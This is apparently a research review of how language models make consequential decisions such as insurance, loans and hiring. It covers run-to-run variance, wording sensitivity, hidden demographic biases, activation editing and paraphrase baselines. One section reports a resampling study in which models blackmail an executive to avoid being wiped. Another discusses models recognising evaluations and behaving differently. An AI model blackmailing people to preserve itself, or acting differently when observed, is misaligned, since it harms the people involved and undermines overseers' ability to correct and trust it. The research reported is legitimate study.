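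A broader comparison, *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026), produced less favourable results. It followed a smaller 2025 study, *Not ready for the bench*, by the same group, which is based mainly at Georgetown University. About 30 people had judged each of its 138 insurance scenarios. In one, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage.

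The researchers subtracted each model's probability of "not covered" from its probability of "covered" and compared the difference with the share of people who chose "covered". GPT-4 did best of the 15 models. Its differences explained 60% of the variation in the human answers and predicted the human majority in 83% of the scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". But GPT-4's probabilities exaggerated how much people agree. The fitted line rose by only 0.26 for each unit of the difference, instead of the 0.5 that would make the two scales match. This means that when GPT-4 went from a certain "not covered" to a certain "covered", the share of people choosing "covered" rose by only 52 percentage points.

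It is also technically difficult to identify one true distribution, because the distribution depends on the temperature. For a one-token decision, changing the temperature from 1 to τ raises the odds to the power 1/τ. If the approval probability is 0.6 at a temperature of 1, the odds are 1.5. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds become 1.5² = 2.25 and the probability rises to 0.69. At a temperature of 2, the probability falls to 0.55. The model and the application are the same in all three cases, so someone has to choose which probability counts as the judgment.

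Averages over many runs can also seem more reassuring than they should. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, had models choose the best of five answers 100 times and measured reliability with McDonald's omega, a statistic from psychological testing. It estimates how much of the variation in a combined score comes from something that all the repetitions have in common. If any two runs have the same correlation *r*, omega for *n* runs is

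ω = *nr* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

With 100 runs and a correlation of just 0.1 between runs, omega is 0.92. This measures the reliability of the combined score from all 100 runs. An applicant who receives the result of only one run gets a far less reliable decision.

### Fixed outputs and accountability

A lender may reply that she needs one decision for each applicant and a way to defend it later. If the output is fixed, an auditor can repeat the calculation and confirm that the model produced the refusal. Two identical files get the same result, and an employee cannot rerun a file until she gets the answer she wants. Software that removes batch effects makes fixed outputs possible on a lender's own servers. Even Joshi and colleagues accept that identical outputs are extremely valuable for debugging and some scientific audits. Kruse proposes a similar safeguard for courts, an "Ordinary Meaning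 Bot" with a locked prompt.

Reproducibility has these advantages, but it is a weak requirement on its own. A lender could convert each file into a number by a fixed formula and refuse the loan whenever the last digit was odd. Anyone could reproduce her decisions, yet they would have nothing to do with the applicants' finances, and adding a comma to a file could reverse the result. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call the corresponding problem in language models "fixed randomness", where a fixed seed only repeats a single draw from the distribution.

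Rewording the file can show whether a fixed answer is arbitrary in this sense. Suppose a lender's model always gives the same decision for the same text, but approves only six of ten versions of an application that state the same facts in different words. If two clerks each pick a version at random, they get different decisions 48% of the time, just as they would if the model approved a single text with a probability of 0.6. Fixing the output has moved the chance from the model's sampling to the clerk's choice of words. If the model approves all ten versions, its fixed answer is much less arbitrary.

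The study by Purushothama and colleagues comes close to this test. They read the probabilities of the first token directly, so random sampling could not affect the results. They asked about coverage in nine ways, for example by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes", adding a negation, or reversing the order of two options. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario gave the same verdict for all nine wordings. The base version of Llama 70B answered "covered" in 83% of the scenarios when that was option A, and in 4% when it was option B. A party who wanted a particular result could try different wordings until one produced it.

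The figure of 9 out of 2,070 exaggerates the problem for everyday questions. In one wording, the model had to answer whether it disagreed with a statement that the customer was not covered, which many people would also find confusing. Most of the models were small, or had little training beyond predicting text. Even so, without the four wordings that caused the most trouble, the verdicts were unanimous only a third of the time. GPT-4 gave the same verdict for at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 scenarios. People saw only one version of each scenario, so the study does not show how much rewording would have affected their answers.

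Newer models may do better. Purushothama and colleagues report that Petersen and colleagues tested GPT-5 on similar scenarios with fewer wordings. With reasoning turned on, it was relatively robust, although its answers still did not correlate well with human ones. *JudgeSense* (2026) used the right control, comparing the effect of rewording with each model's ordinary disagreement with itself. Across 25 model judges and 880 items, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on a task with ordered ratings and by at most 0.057 on the others. The effect of wording that goes unseen in a fixed output therefore depends heavily on the task.

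A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer in all 12 responses for 25 of 30 items, and four of those 25 answers were wrong. An auditor who reran the model would get the same wrong answers. Fixed outputs can therefore establish what the model decided, which is part of accountability, but the lender still has to show that the decision was right and did not depend on irrelevant details.

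### Resampling the reasoning behind a decision

Variation between runs is also useful, because it allows a tester to check the reasons that a model writes before deciding. By resampling, she can replace one sentence and see how often the decision changes. Macar and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Record a chain of thought and choose a sentence in it.
2. Cut the text just before that sentence and let the model continue 100 times.
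3. Keep the continuations whose first sentence has a clearly different meaning from the original.
4. Compare their outcomes with the outcomes when the original sentence is present.

The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of outcomes. In the loan example, the model might refuse in 74% of continuations that include the sentence about high debts and in 70% of those that replace it. The divergence is then 0.70 ln(0.70/0.74) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.26) ≈ 0.004. The sentence would have contributed little to the refusal, even if it was the only reason the model gave.

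This first measure can miss an idea's effect if the idea reappears after being removed. If the model leaves out the debts in one sentence but mentions them two sentences later, the outcome may stay the same even though the debts matter. Macar and colleagues therefore remove the idea each time it reappears and count how many removals it takes before the idea stops reappearing, which they call its resilience. A stricter version of the importance measure uses only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

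The researchers applied the method to a scenario in which a model is a company's email assistant. It reads that the company will wipe it at five o'clock and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. Their reasoning may include statements that their own survival comes first, and a reader could easily take these for the motive. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and resampled from every sentence.

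The statements about survival had little effect. They disappeared after about one to four attempts, fewer than for any other kind of sentence, and their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, that would be a change of two to four percentage points. Sentences that laid out a plan, such as emailing the executive about the affair, mattered more. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were rationalisations of the decision. They leave open whether the models were trying to preserve themselves, because a goal could influence the internal computation without appearing in the text.

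Earlier researchers had often tested a model's reasoning by inserting sentences they wrote themselves. Macar and colleagues compared these with sentences the model produced when resampled from the same point. Both expressed ideas that might discourage blackmail, such as doubt or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences had small and unstable effects, as did sentences from other models or from the same model in another context. The resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

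The likely reason is that an inserted sentence often does not fit the surrounding text, so the model ignores it or corrects it in the next few lines. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of the inserted sentences had no visible effect on the text after them, compared with 11% of the resampled ones. A tester who inserted "I should reconsider" and saw no change might wrongly conclude that doubt does not influence the model. But a larger effect is not necessarily a more accurate measure, because a sentence that the model writes itself may both express doubt and introduce a different plan, and the measured effect would then include both.

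Resampling can also show how an influence builds up over many sentences. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model wrote after seeing a hint it never mentioned, and put increasingly long portions of it into a prompt without the hint. The share of runs that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. They call this "nudged reasoning". Each step may look reasonable on its own while the whole chain favours one answer, so a reader looking for a false sentence may not find one.

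The main drawback is the amount of computation required. At 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of thought with 50 sentences requires 5,000 continuations, and 20 such chains require 100,000, not counting further attempts to remove ideas that return. The tester also needs a model that she can stop and restart in the middle of its reasoning. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works. A lender could use it to investigate a disputed refusal, but could hardly use it to check every application.

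## Searching hiring and loan decisions for factors the model does not mention, 2025–2026

Resampling starts from the reasoning a model wrote, which may leave out the factor that matters. Varying a postcode tests a factor that someone already suspects, but an employer who screens thousands of résumés may not suspect any factor in particular. Even when the employer does suspect a factor, a test can miss it if the invented cases are too unlike the real ones.

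### How realistic details brought a bias back

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied models that decide whether to interview a job candidate. Earlier researchers had compared résumés that differed only in the candidate's name or pronouns, and found that an instruction not to discriminate removed most differences in the models' decisions. Karvonen and Marks got the same result with a simple prompt, where four open models chose Black and white candidates for interviews at rates that differed by at most about two percentage points.

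Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. The instructions against discrimination stayed the same, but the gaps returned. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. Across all models and settings, the largest gaps were about 12 points, or 15 for individual versions of the instruction. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men. They suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained after they removed it.

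GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points by race when the prompt included Meta's description and allowed only a yes or no answer. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote a short chain of thought first, but came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whether a test found a gap therefore depended on which prompt it used.

Karvonen and Marks searched the chains of thought for keywords and had GPT-4o read them, but found no justification that mentioned race or gender. They also looked at Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 résumés where the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no acknowledgement of either. Some of those decisions may have changed by chance, but the model had favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points in that setting, so chance cannot account for the whole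 pattern.

### Removing race and gender from the activations

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of the open models. They recorded the average activation for inputs that signal one group and the average for inputs that signal the other, and took the difference between the two as a direction. They rescaled this direction to allow for how much each number normally varies. If **u** is the direction, with length 1, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it, the edit changes an activation **v** to

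**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**.

The researchers applied a method called affine concept editing to the race and gender directions at every token and in every layer. It moves each activation to the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along a direction and leaves everything at right angles to that direction unchanged. For example, if white-sounding names have an average position of 6 and Black-sounding names an average of 2, every activation moves to 4. A simpler form of ablation, which sets the position to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

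The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting and usually to less than one. It lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Where there had been no bias to correct, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edit did not close the gaps just by disrupting the decisions.

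Removing the race direction also worked where deleting names would not have. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymised résumés, and the models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. Removing the direction greatly reduced this gap. A college can also signal prestige or region, as the researchers acknowledge, but they had computed the direction from separate invented cases that had nothing to do with colleges. The reduction is therefore good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college. In the loan file, such an edit might also remove the influence of an ethnic origin that the model infers from the local bank branch.

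### When an invented case predicts real behaviour

A counterfactual pair also keeps the instructions, the employer and the answer format the same. If any of these affects how much the varied fact matters, the result may not hold elsewhere. The results from the simple prompts were accurate for prompts of that kind, but they may not apply to prompts where these details differ.

Part of the reason may be that a decision changes easily only when it is close. If a name multiplies the odds of an interview by 1.5, a candidate whose chance was 50% now has a chance of 60%, but one whose chance was 98% rises only to 98.7%. In an extreme case, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone when told to accept only the top 10%, so Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that setting instead.

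A model may also recognise an invented case as a test and behave differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this can bias results in either direction, because a model might behave well when it thinks it is observed, or badly when it infers that its actions have no consequences. Such recognition seems common. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports it in a study of 37 open models, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a probe could distinguish test prompts from real ones in the activations of all six models it examined. But a probe can find information that a model never uses, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they write that they are in a test.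 In Anthropic's experiments with the J-space, however, removing representations such as "fake" sometimes produced malicious behaviour. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) adds that some tasks are recognisable as tests because nobody yet uses models for them. This should be less of a problem for résumé screening, which companies already automate.

Even the more detailed prompts of Karvonen and Marks lacked things that real hiring prompts contain, most obviously a full job description. Adding realistic detail improves a test, but its results may still not carry over to real hiring decisions.

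### An automated search

Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of what to test. They applied their method to 1,336 résumés paired with a job description, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. It works as follows:

1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 texts and proposes concepts that might affect a decision, without seeing any of the tested model's answers.
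2. Another language model writes two versions of each application, one that expresses the concept and one that does not. A third grades up to 100 of these pairs on how well they isolate the concept, and the method keeps a concept only if at least 75% of its pairs get one of the top two grades out of five.
3. The tested model reasons about the original applications and decides them. If it cites a concept as a reason in more than 30% of its responses, the method discards that concept.
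4. The tested model decides each version once, starting with 200 applications and continuing with more in stages.
5. The method collects the discordant pairs, in which the two versions got different decisions. It discards the concept if the model cites it in more than 30% of them.
6. It applies McNemar's test, which checks whether the discordant pairs favour one version more often than chance would explain.

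The more concepts one tests, the more will pass by chance. Of the 152 concepts that reached the third step for loans, 84 remained after removing the 68 that Claude Sonnet 4 cited too often in its ordinary reasoning. At the usual 5% level, about four of 84 concepts with no effect would appear significant. Arcuschin and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of concepts, so each needs a p-value below about 0.0006. They also check the results after each stage, which raises the chance of a false positive, so they require even stronger evidence in the early stages. They stop testing a concept once the evidence is strong enough or success has become very unlikely.

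With the 30% threshold, a concept can count as "unmentioned" even if the model sometimes mentions it. Most concepts were far from the threshold. Of those with at least one discordant pair, 55% had citation rates above 50%, 27% had rates of 10% or less, and only 8% fell between 20% and 40%, so a somewhat different threshold would not have changed much.

The definition of a citation matters more. The method counts a fact from the application as cited if the model dismisses it as irrelevant, but not if the model only repeats it. If a model writes that the applicant's ethnicity plays no role even though it changes the model's decisions, the method treats ethnicity as mentioned and discards it. Such a false denial is arguably worse than not mentioning ethnicity at all, but it would not appear in the results.

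### What seven models left out

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. Each model's decisions were affected by at least one factor it did not mention, and most effects were between 2 and 5 percentage points. All gender effects favoured women and all race or ethnicity effects favoured minorities, as in the earlier hiring study. They also found three factors that the earlier study had not tested: Spanish fluency, good English and a formal tone.

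| Factor that raised approval | Task | Unmentioned effect, in percentage points | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Spanish | Hiring | QwQ-32B 4.0 | All six cited it |
| Good English | Loans | Gemma 3 27B 4.8, Gemma 3 12B 3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.1 | Not significant or not tested |
| Formal tone | Loans | Gemma 3 27B 4.4, Gemma 3 12B 3.3 | Not significant or not tested |
| Minority ethnicity | Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 6.0 | Four cited it; two not significant or not tested |
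| Minority religion | Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 3.7 | All six cited it |

In one pair from the loan task, the applicant is a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564. In the version that listed him as Caucasian, Claude wrote that the income was implausible for a janitor and might indicate fraud. In the version that listed him as African American, Claude called the same income strong and approved the loan.

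The models differed mainly in what they mentioned. In 67.5% of its ordinary responses to the university task, Grok discussed whether the applicant seemed to belong to a racial minority, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok wrote that the name Shanice suggested an underrepresented minority and that this added diversity. The method reported no unmentioned factors for Grok in that task, but this reflects how openly Grok discussed race and does not show that race had no effect on its decisions.

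Missing entries are also hard to interpret because the published tables use one label both for concepts that had no significant effect and for concepts that nobody tested on that model. According to a caption, only 17% of the cells without an effect carry this label, but in the tables about two thirds do. Readers therefore cannot conclude from these tables that GPT-4.1 ignores formal language in loan applications.

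An unmentioned factor is not necessarily improper, and Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect. A company might value Spanish, for example. In their example of a résumé that QwQ accepted only with Spanish added, QwQ's response even includes the statement that the candidate's "bilingualism" suited Meta's needs. Spanish was still classified as unmentioned because QwQ cited it in only 11.8% of the responses that counted.

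Training a model to reason did not make it more likely to mention the factors that affected its decisions. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct have the same base model, but only QwQ received reinforcement learning for reasoning. In the loan task, the researchers discarded 97.0% of QwQ's statistically significant factors and 97.2% of Qwen2.5's because the model had mentioned them, which left three unmentioned factors for each model. In earlier work by Chua and Evans, reasoning models had acknowledged planted hints far more often than ordinary models. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that a model can put a planted hint into words more easily than a preference it acquired in training.

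### The arithmetic behind one effect

Let *b* be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the version with the concept, and *c* the number in which it approves only the version without it. Pairs with two approvals or two refusals do not enter McNemar's test. If the concept has no influence, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

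will usually lie between −2 and 2. The size of the effect is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of all pairs.

Claude approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Arcuschin and colleagues give a p-value of 9.15 × 10⁻⁷ over 2,500 applications, which corresponds to a *z* of about 4.91. If *b* is the number of pairs where the decision favoured the minority religion and *c* the number where it favoured the majority religion, then *b* − *c* is 0.037 × 2,500 = 92.5, and *b* + *c* must be (92.5/4.91)², or about 355. The decision therefore changed in about 355 pairs, with roughly 224 favouring the minority religion and 131 favouring the majority religion. About 37% of the changed decisions went in the opposite direction to the reported effect.

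These counts are calculated from the published figures, which do not quite agree. A table lists the test as stopped early, and its confidence interval, 0.4 to 7.0 points, is wider than an interval of this type can be with 2,500 pairs. Claude's ethnicity test in the same task ended at 1,490 pairs. If the religion test did too, there were about 126 discordant pairs, 91 in one direction and 35 (28%) in the other.

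The interval is also wider than it needs to be, because its formula treats the two versions as if they came from unrelated applicants. With 91 and 35 discordant pairs out of 1,490, an interval that accounts for the pairing runs from about 2.2 to 5.2 points. The same formula explains why a third of the reported effects have intervals that include zero even though they passed a much stricter test.

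If a model answers partly at random, some decisions should change in each direction. Arcuschin and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and collected one response per version. If the model approves an application with a probability of 0.6 whichever religion the application names, the two versions get different decisions 48% of the time, as would two runs of the same version. In 1,000 such pairs, about 240 decisions change each way, so *b* − *c* stays near zero. A tester who counted only the total number of changes would wrongly conclude that religion had a large effect.

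Random changes that cancel out still make real effects harder to detect, because they increase *b* + *c* without increasing *b* − *c*. With 200 more such changes among the 1,490 pairs, *z* would fall from 4.91 to about 3.05, and the p-value would rise to 0.002, above the corrected threshold.

Chance also limits what a single example can show. If all 35 pairs in the opposite direction were due to chance, about 35 of the 91 in the reported direction probably were too, and more than half of the discordant pairs would have had nothing to do with religion. Arcuschin and colleagues illustrate the effect with an applicant, Miguel Garcia, whose debts Claude describes as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by his creditworthiness in the other. Religion may have caused that difference, or the two runs may have differed anyway.

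Real effects can cancel in the same way. If a woman's name helps in applications for one kind of job and hurts equally in another, *b* and *c* are equal and the test detects no effect. The hiring task used only one job description, for a software engineer, so it could not have shown such a pattern.

### Language models as editors and graders

McNemar's test cannot separate the concept from anything else that consistently changes with it. In step 2, language models write the edits and check them. The check removed 235 of 556 concepts. One was résumé length, because shortening a résumé also removed achievements and job details. A human rater's grades were within one point of the model's in 80% of 75 pairs. That is reasonable agreement, but on a five-point scale it allows many disagreements about individual pairs. A concept can also pass even if a quarter of its pairs are poor.

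Edits meant to test the Spanish factor can also add work experience. Some edited résumés state that the candidate is fluent in Spanish, while others add that she translated technical documents. In 2026, researchers separately examined whether a change of wording alone could produce effects as small as these.

What counts as a citation also depends on the grader, GPT-5-mini. The researchers compared it with two human annotators, both among the paper's authors, on 100 responses, and it agreed with their consensus on 84. In most of its errors, it counted a citation where the humans did not, for instance when a model merely described the purpose of a loan. Such errors make the search miss unmentioned factors, and rarely make it report false ones.

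To test the whole method on known cases, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants. They told it to hide the preference in 40 configurations and to state it openly in another 40. The method found 34 of the hidden preferences and correctly discarded all 40 open ones. In all six failures, the grader had mistaken related words for a citation of the hidden factor. But the hidden preference was to always approve one kind of applicant and always reject the other, which should produce a far larger effect than 3 or 4 points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how many small effects the method misses. Five repetitions of the loan search with Gemma 3 12B are better evidence. All five found an effect of gender and four found effects of English and formal tone, but only two found an effect of minority ethnicity.

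The method also can't test a concept unless the first language model proposes it or a person adds it. Nobody can tell from the results which concepts are missing.

### Credentials and framing

*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tests three kinds of change chosen in advance, two of them not demographic. Its framework, ICE-Guard, includes 3,000 short cases from ten areas, such as hiring, lending, medicine and finance. A demographic change replaces a name or other sign of identity. An authority change replaces a prestigious source with a less prestigious one, such as a Harvard study with one from a community college. A framing change restates the same fact, so that "95% of patients survived" becomes "5% of patients died".

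The researchers measured the flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision changed, for 11 models. It averaged 5.8% for authority, 5.0% for framing and 2.2% for demographic changes. They conclude that research has focused too narrowly on demographics. The largest effects were in finance, where authority changed 22.6% of decisions and framing changed 20.4%. In one case, a model recommended buying a share when the analysis came from JP Morgan's top analyst, but only holding it when the same figures came from a retail investor's blog.

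A flip rate counts changes in both directions, so random changes do not cancel as they do in McNemar's test. Basu and Chakraborty estimated this noise with 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or one synonym, and got a flip rate of about 5%. The averages for authority and framing are barely above 5%, and the demographic average is below it. Without finance, the averages for authority and framing would be about 3.9% and 3.3%. Swapping a name is unlikely to change a model's answers less often than changing a comma, so the 5% estimate may be too high for these cases. Either way, the three averages are too close to the noise to support a general ranking.

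The finance results are well above it, but they come from few cases. Each model answered only about 300 of the 3,000 cases in this experiment, ten for each combination of area and type of change. If all models received the same ten, a few unusual cases could account for much of the result. It is also debatable whether authority should be irrelevant, since an investor may have good reason to trust a bank's analyst more than an anonymous blog, even when both cite the same figures. Framing is easier to judge because the two statements about survival mean the same thing.

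Basu and Chakraborty also tried to keep such factors out of the decision. They had the language model only extract facts from the case, such as a credit score, and an ordinary program apply fixed rules to them. This reduced the flip rate for seven of nine models, in one case from 5.5% to zero. GPT-5.2's flip rate rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it extracted the facts inconsistently. Writing the rules also requires the same expert knowledge as building the dedicated test sets for the welfare benefit.

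To check realism, Basu and Chakraborty built 300 criminal cases from the charges, prior records and ages of real defendants, using data that ProPublica journalists had published about COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. GPT-5.2 changed its decision more often on these cases than the 11 models did overall on the invented ones, and Basu and Chakraborty infer that their invented cases understate the problem. But the comparison changes the model as well as the cases, so GPT-5.2 may simply be less stable on criminal cases than the other models.

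## Separating a changed fact from its changed wording, 2026

Changing a comma or one synonym reversed about 5% of the decisions in Basu and Chakraborty's experiment, about as many as replacing a prestigious source with a less prestigious one did. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues argue that this problem affects counterfactual pairs in general. A tester cannot change a fact in a text without changing words, and language models react to changed words even when the facts stay the same.

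Their main example uses 919 diagnosis questions from medical exams, after removing questions in which the patient's gender matters clinically. They swapped every gendered word, so that "he" became "she" and "male" became "female". Separately, they had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one sentence of each original question, changing about as many tokens as the swap had. The table shows how often two smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 changed their answers after each kind of edit. The counts are calculated from the percentages.

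| Model | Changed after gender swap | Changed after paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% (137 answers) | 14.1% (130 answers) | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% (68 answers) | 6.0% (55 answers) | 0.04 |

For the smaller model, the difference is about seven questions out of 919. A researcher who tested only the gender swap might have reported that gender determines one diagnosis in seven.

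The abstract mentions only the smaller model. For the larger one, the swap changed 13 more answers than the paraphrase, a statistically significant difference. Even the result for the smaller model does not rule out an effect of gender. Its p-value of 0.27 implies a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the swap could be changing up to about 3% more answers than the paraphrase.

### Every edit is a compound treatment

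In causal inference, a compound treatment combines several changes, so a measured effect could come from any of them. Yang and colleagues argue that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment, because it combines the intended change with a change in wording. A file can indicate that an applicant lives in the poor district by giving a postcode, a street name or the name of a bank branch. The district has a single effect on the model's decision only if all these ways of indicating it have the same effect, an assumption known as treatment variation irrelevance.

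A prompt's wording can affect a model's answer in ways nobody would think to explain. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses counterfactual experiments to test explanations of model behaviour, gives the example of a story whose heroine's name changes from Sarah to Anna after minor changes to the prompt. The study filters out such cases on the grounds that nobody can be expected to predict them.

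Yang and colleagues list three ways to deal with compound treatments. A tester can define the change so narrowly that its versions no longer differ, try many wordings and show that the effect is stable, or estimate an average effect over the wordings used and check whether it is larger than the effect of harmless rewording. Yang and colleagues choose a version of the third.

### Measuring the change against a paraphrase

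The paraphrase baseline works as follows:

1. Make the targeted edit and calculate the share of tokens it changes.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original, changing the same share of tokens to within half a percentage point. It gets up to 50 attempts.
3. Run the tested model on the original, the edited version and the paraphrase.
4. Measure how far the edit and the paraphrase each moved the output, and test whether the edit moved it further.

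It is important to compare a factual edit with a paraphrase that changes the same share of tokens. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens changed by a paraphrase from 5% to 60%, Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. A gender swap that changes 3% of the tokens would seem harmless compared with a paraphrase that rewrites half the text.

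The flip rate misses any change that does not reverse the answer, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. Yang and colleagues therefore prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the two distributions P and Q with their average M:

JSD = ½ Σ P(*y*) log₂ [P(*y*)/M(*y*)] + ½ Σ Q(*y*) log₂ [Q(*y*)/M(*y*)].

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no answer in common. In this case, the probability of "yes" under M is 0.90. The first sum is 0.024 and the second is 0.018, so the divergence is 0.021. A fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49 would count as a flip, but its divergence is only 0.0003.

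If a paraphrase of the same text lowers the probability of "yes" only to 0.93, its divergence is 0.001, and the edit's divergence is 0.020 higher. A paired t-test then checks whether the average difference across all the texts is above zero. Pairing helps because some texts are close cases in which any change has a large effect.

The divergence has no sign, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 counts the same as a rise from 0.85 to 0.95. If the tester suspects bias against a particular group, Yang and colleagues recommend a regression:

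Δᵢ = β*d*ᵢ + εᵢ.

Δᵢ is the score of the edited text minus the score of the paraphrase. For a gender swap, *d*ᵢ is 1 if the edit makes the person female and −1 if it makes the person male. εᵢ is the remaining variation. If the data contain equally many edits in each direction, any effect of editing itself cancels out. For instance, if replacing pronouns lowered the score by 0.3 in both directions, β would not change.

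### What remained of four earlier findings

MedPerturb is a medical benchmark whose creators had reported that changes in gender and style affected language models more than they did human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 100 patient descriptions with two Llama 3.1 models. The models decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed resources such as laboratory tests. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, added uncertain phrases such as "maybe", or made the language more colourful.

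Four edits, three questions, five measures and two models gave 120 tests against the paraphrase baseline. Only five were significant after the Bonferroni correction, all involving colourful language and the smaller model. No test showed an effect of gender.

The paraphrases for the gender edits were well matched, with 196 of 200 within the tolerance. The colourful and uncertain versions often changed more than half of the tokens, and most of their paraphrases changed fewer. A paraphrase that changes too little makes an edit look more influential, so the mismatch may have exaggerated the effect of colourful language, but it cannot explain the negative results.

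A second control compared the edits with repeated runs of the unchanged prompt. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repetition did, but in 12 of those 14 its effect did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. Running each version many times therefore cannot replace testing reworded versions. The two controls used different statistics, so Yang and colleagues do not claim that the choice of baseline explains the whole difference.

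The next experiment repeated Q-Pain, a 2021 study of pain treatment in which GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards, had denied treatment to Asian men more often than to other groups. This time, five of 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant. For four of those five, paraphrasing the description also had a significant effect on the probability of denying treatment.

Each of these tests compared one effect with zero, so they do not show whether the demographic effects were larger than the paraphrase effects. A separate regression compared the two directly and found no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian patients relative to paraphrased descriptions of white patients, in GPT-2 or two newer Qwen3 models. But the estimates for GPT-2 depended on the baseline. When Yang and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to the descriptions of white patients instead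 of paraphrasing them, both estimates moved by 0.083 towards a disadvantage, and the one for Asian patients reached −0.087, which was significant.

Two Qwen3 models showed a gender bias in classifying biographies even when gender swaps were compared with paraphrases. The models had to decide whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 0.6. The biographies usually made the profession so clear that this shift rarely changed the answer. For the larger model, the gender swap flipped only 0.7% more answers than paraphrasing did. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's excess flip rate was no longer significant, but the regression still detected the bias easily.

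The fourth reanalysis used DiscrimEval, a set of 70 invented decisions about people. Yang and colleagues started from a reference profile of a white man aged 60 and tested 14 changes to his gender, race or age. In Llama 3.1 70B, changing "white" to "Black" raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 73%. Yet none of the 14 changes moved the output significantly further than a paraphrase did.

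### Equal flip rates can hide a bias

The biography and DiscrimEval results differ partly because Yang and colleagues used a directional test for the biographies but only undirected ones for DiscrimEval. Two edits can cause the same number of changes even if one favours a group and the other doesn't.

Suppose a lending model approves a file with probability 0.5 when it contains one postcode and 0.7 when it contains another. If each version is run once, the two decisions differ with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. Two runs of the first version also differ half the time. The second postcode brings 20 more approvals per 100 files on average, yet changing the postcode produces different decisions no more often than rerunning the first version does.

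The Jensen–Shannon divergence has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose each paraphrase shifts the log-odds of approval by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Changing the postcode causes random shifts of the same size but also lowers the log-odds by 0.3 every time. With 100 files, the average shift is −0.3 with a standard error of 0.1, so a directional test detects it (*z* = 3). For small shifts, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the shift. The average squared shift is 1.09 for the postcode change and 1 for the paraphrase. With 100 files, the standard error of their difference is about 0.21, so *z* is about 0.4, and the tester would need almost 5,000 files to reach *z* = 3.

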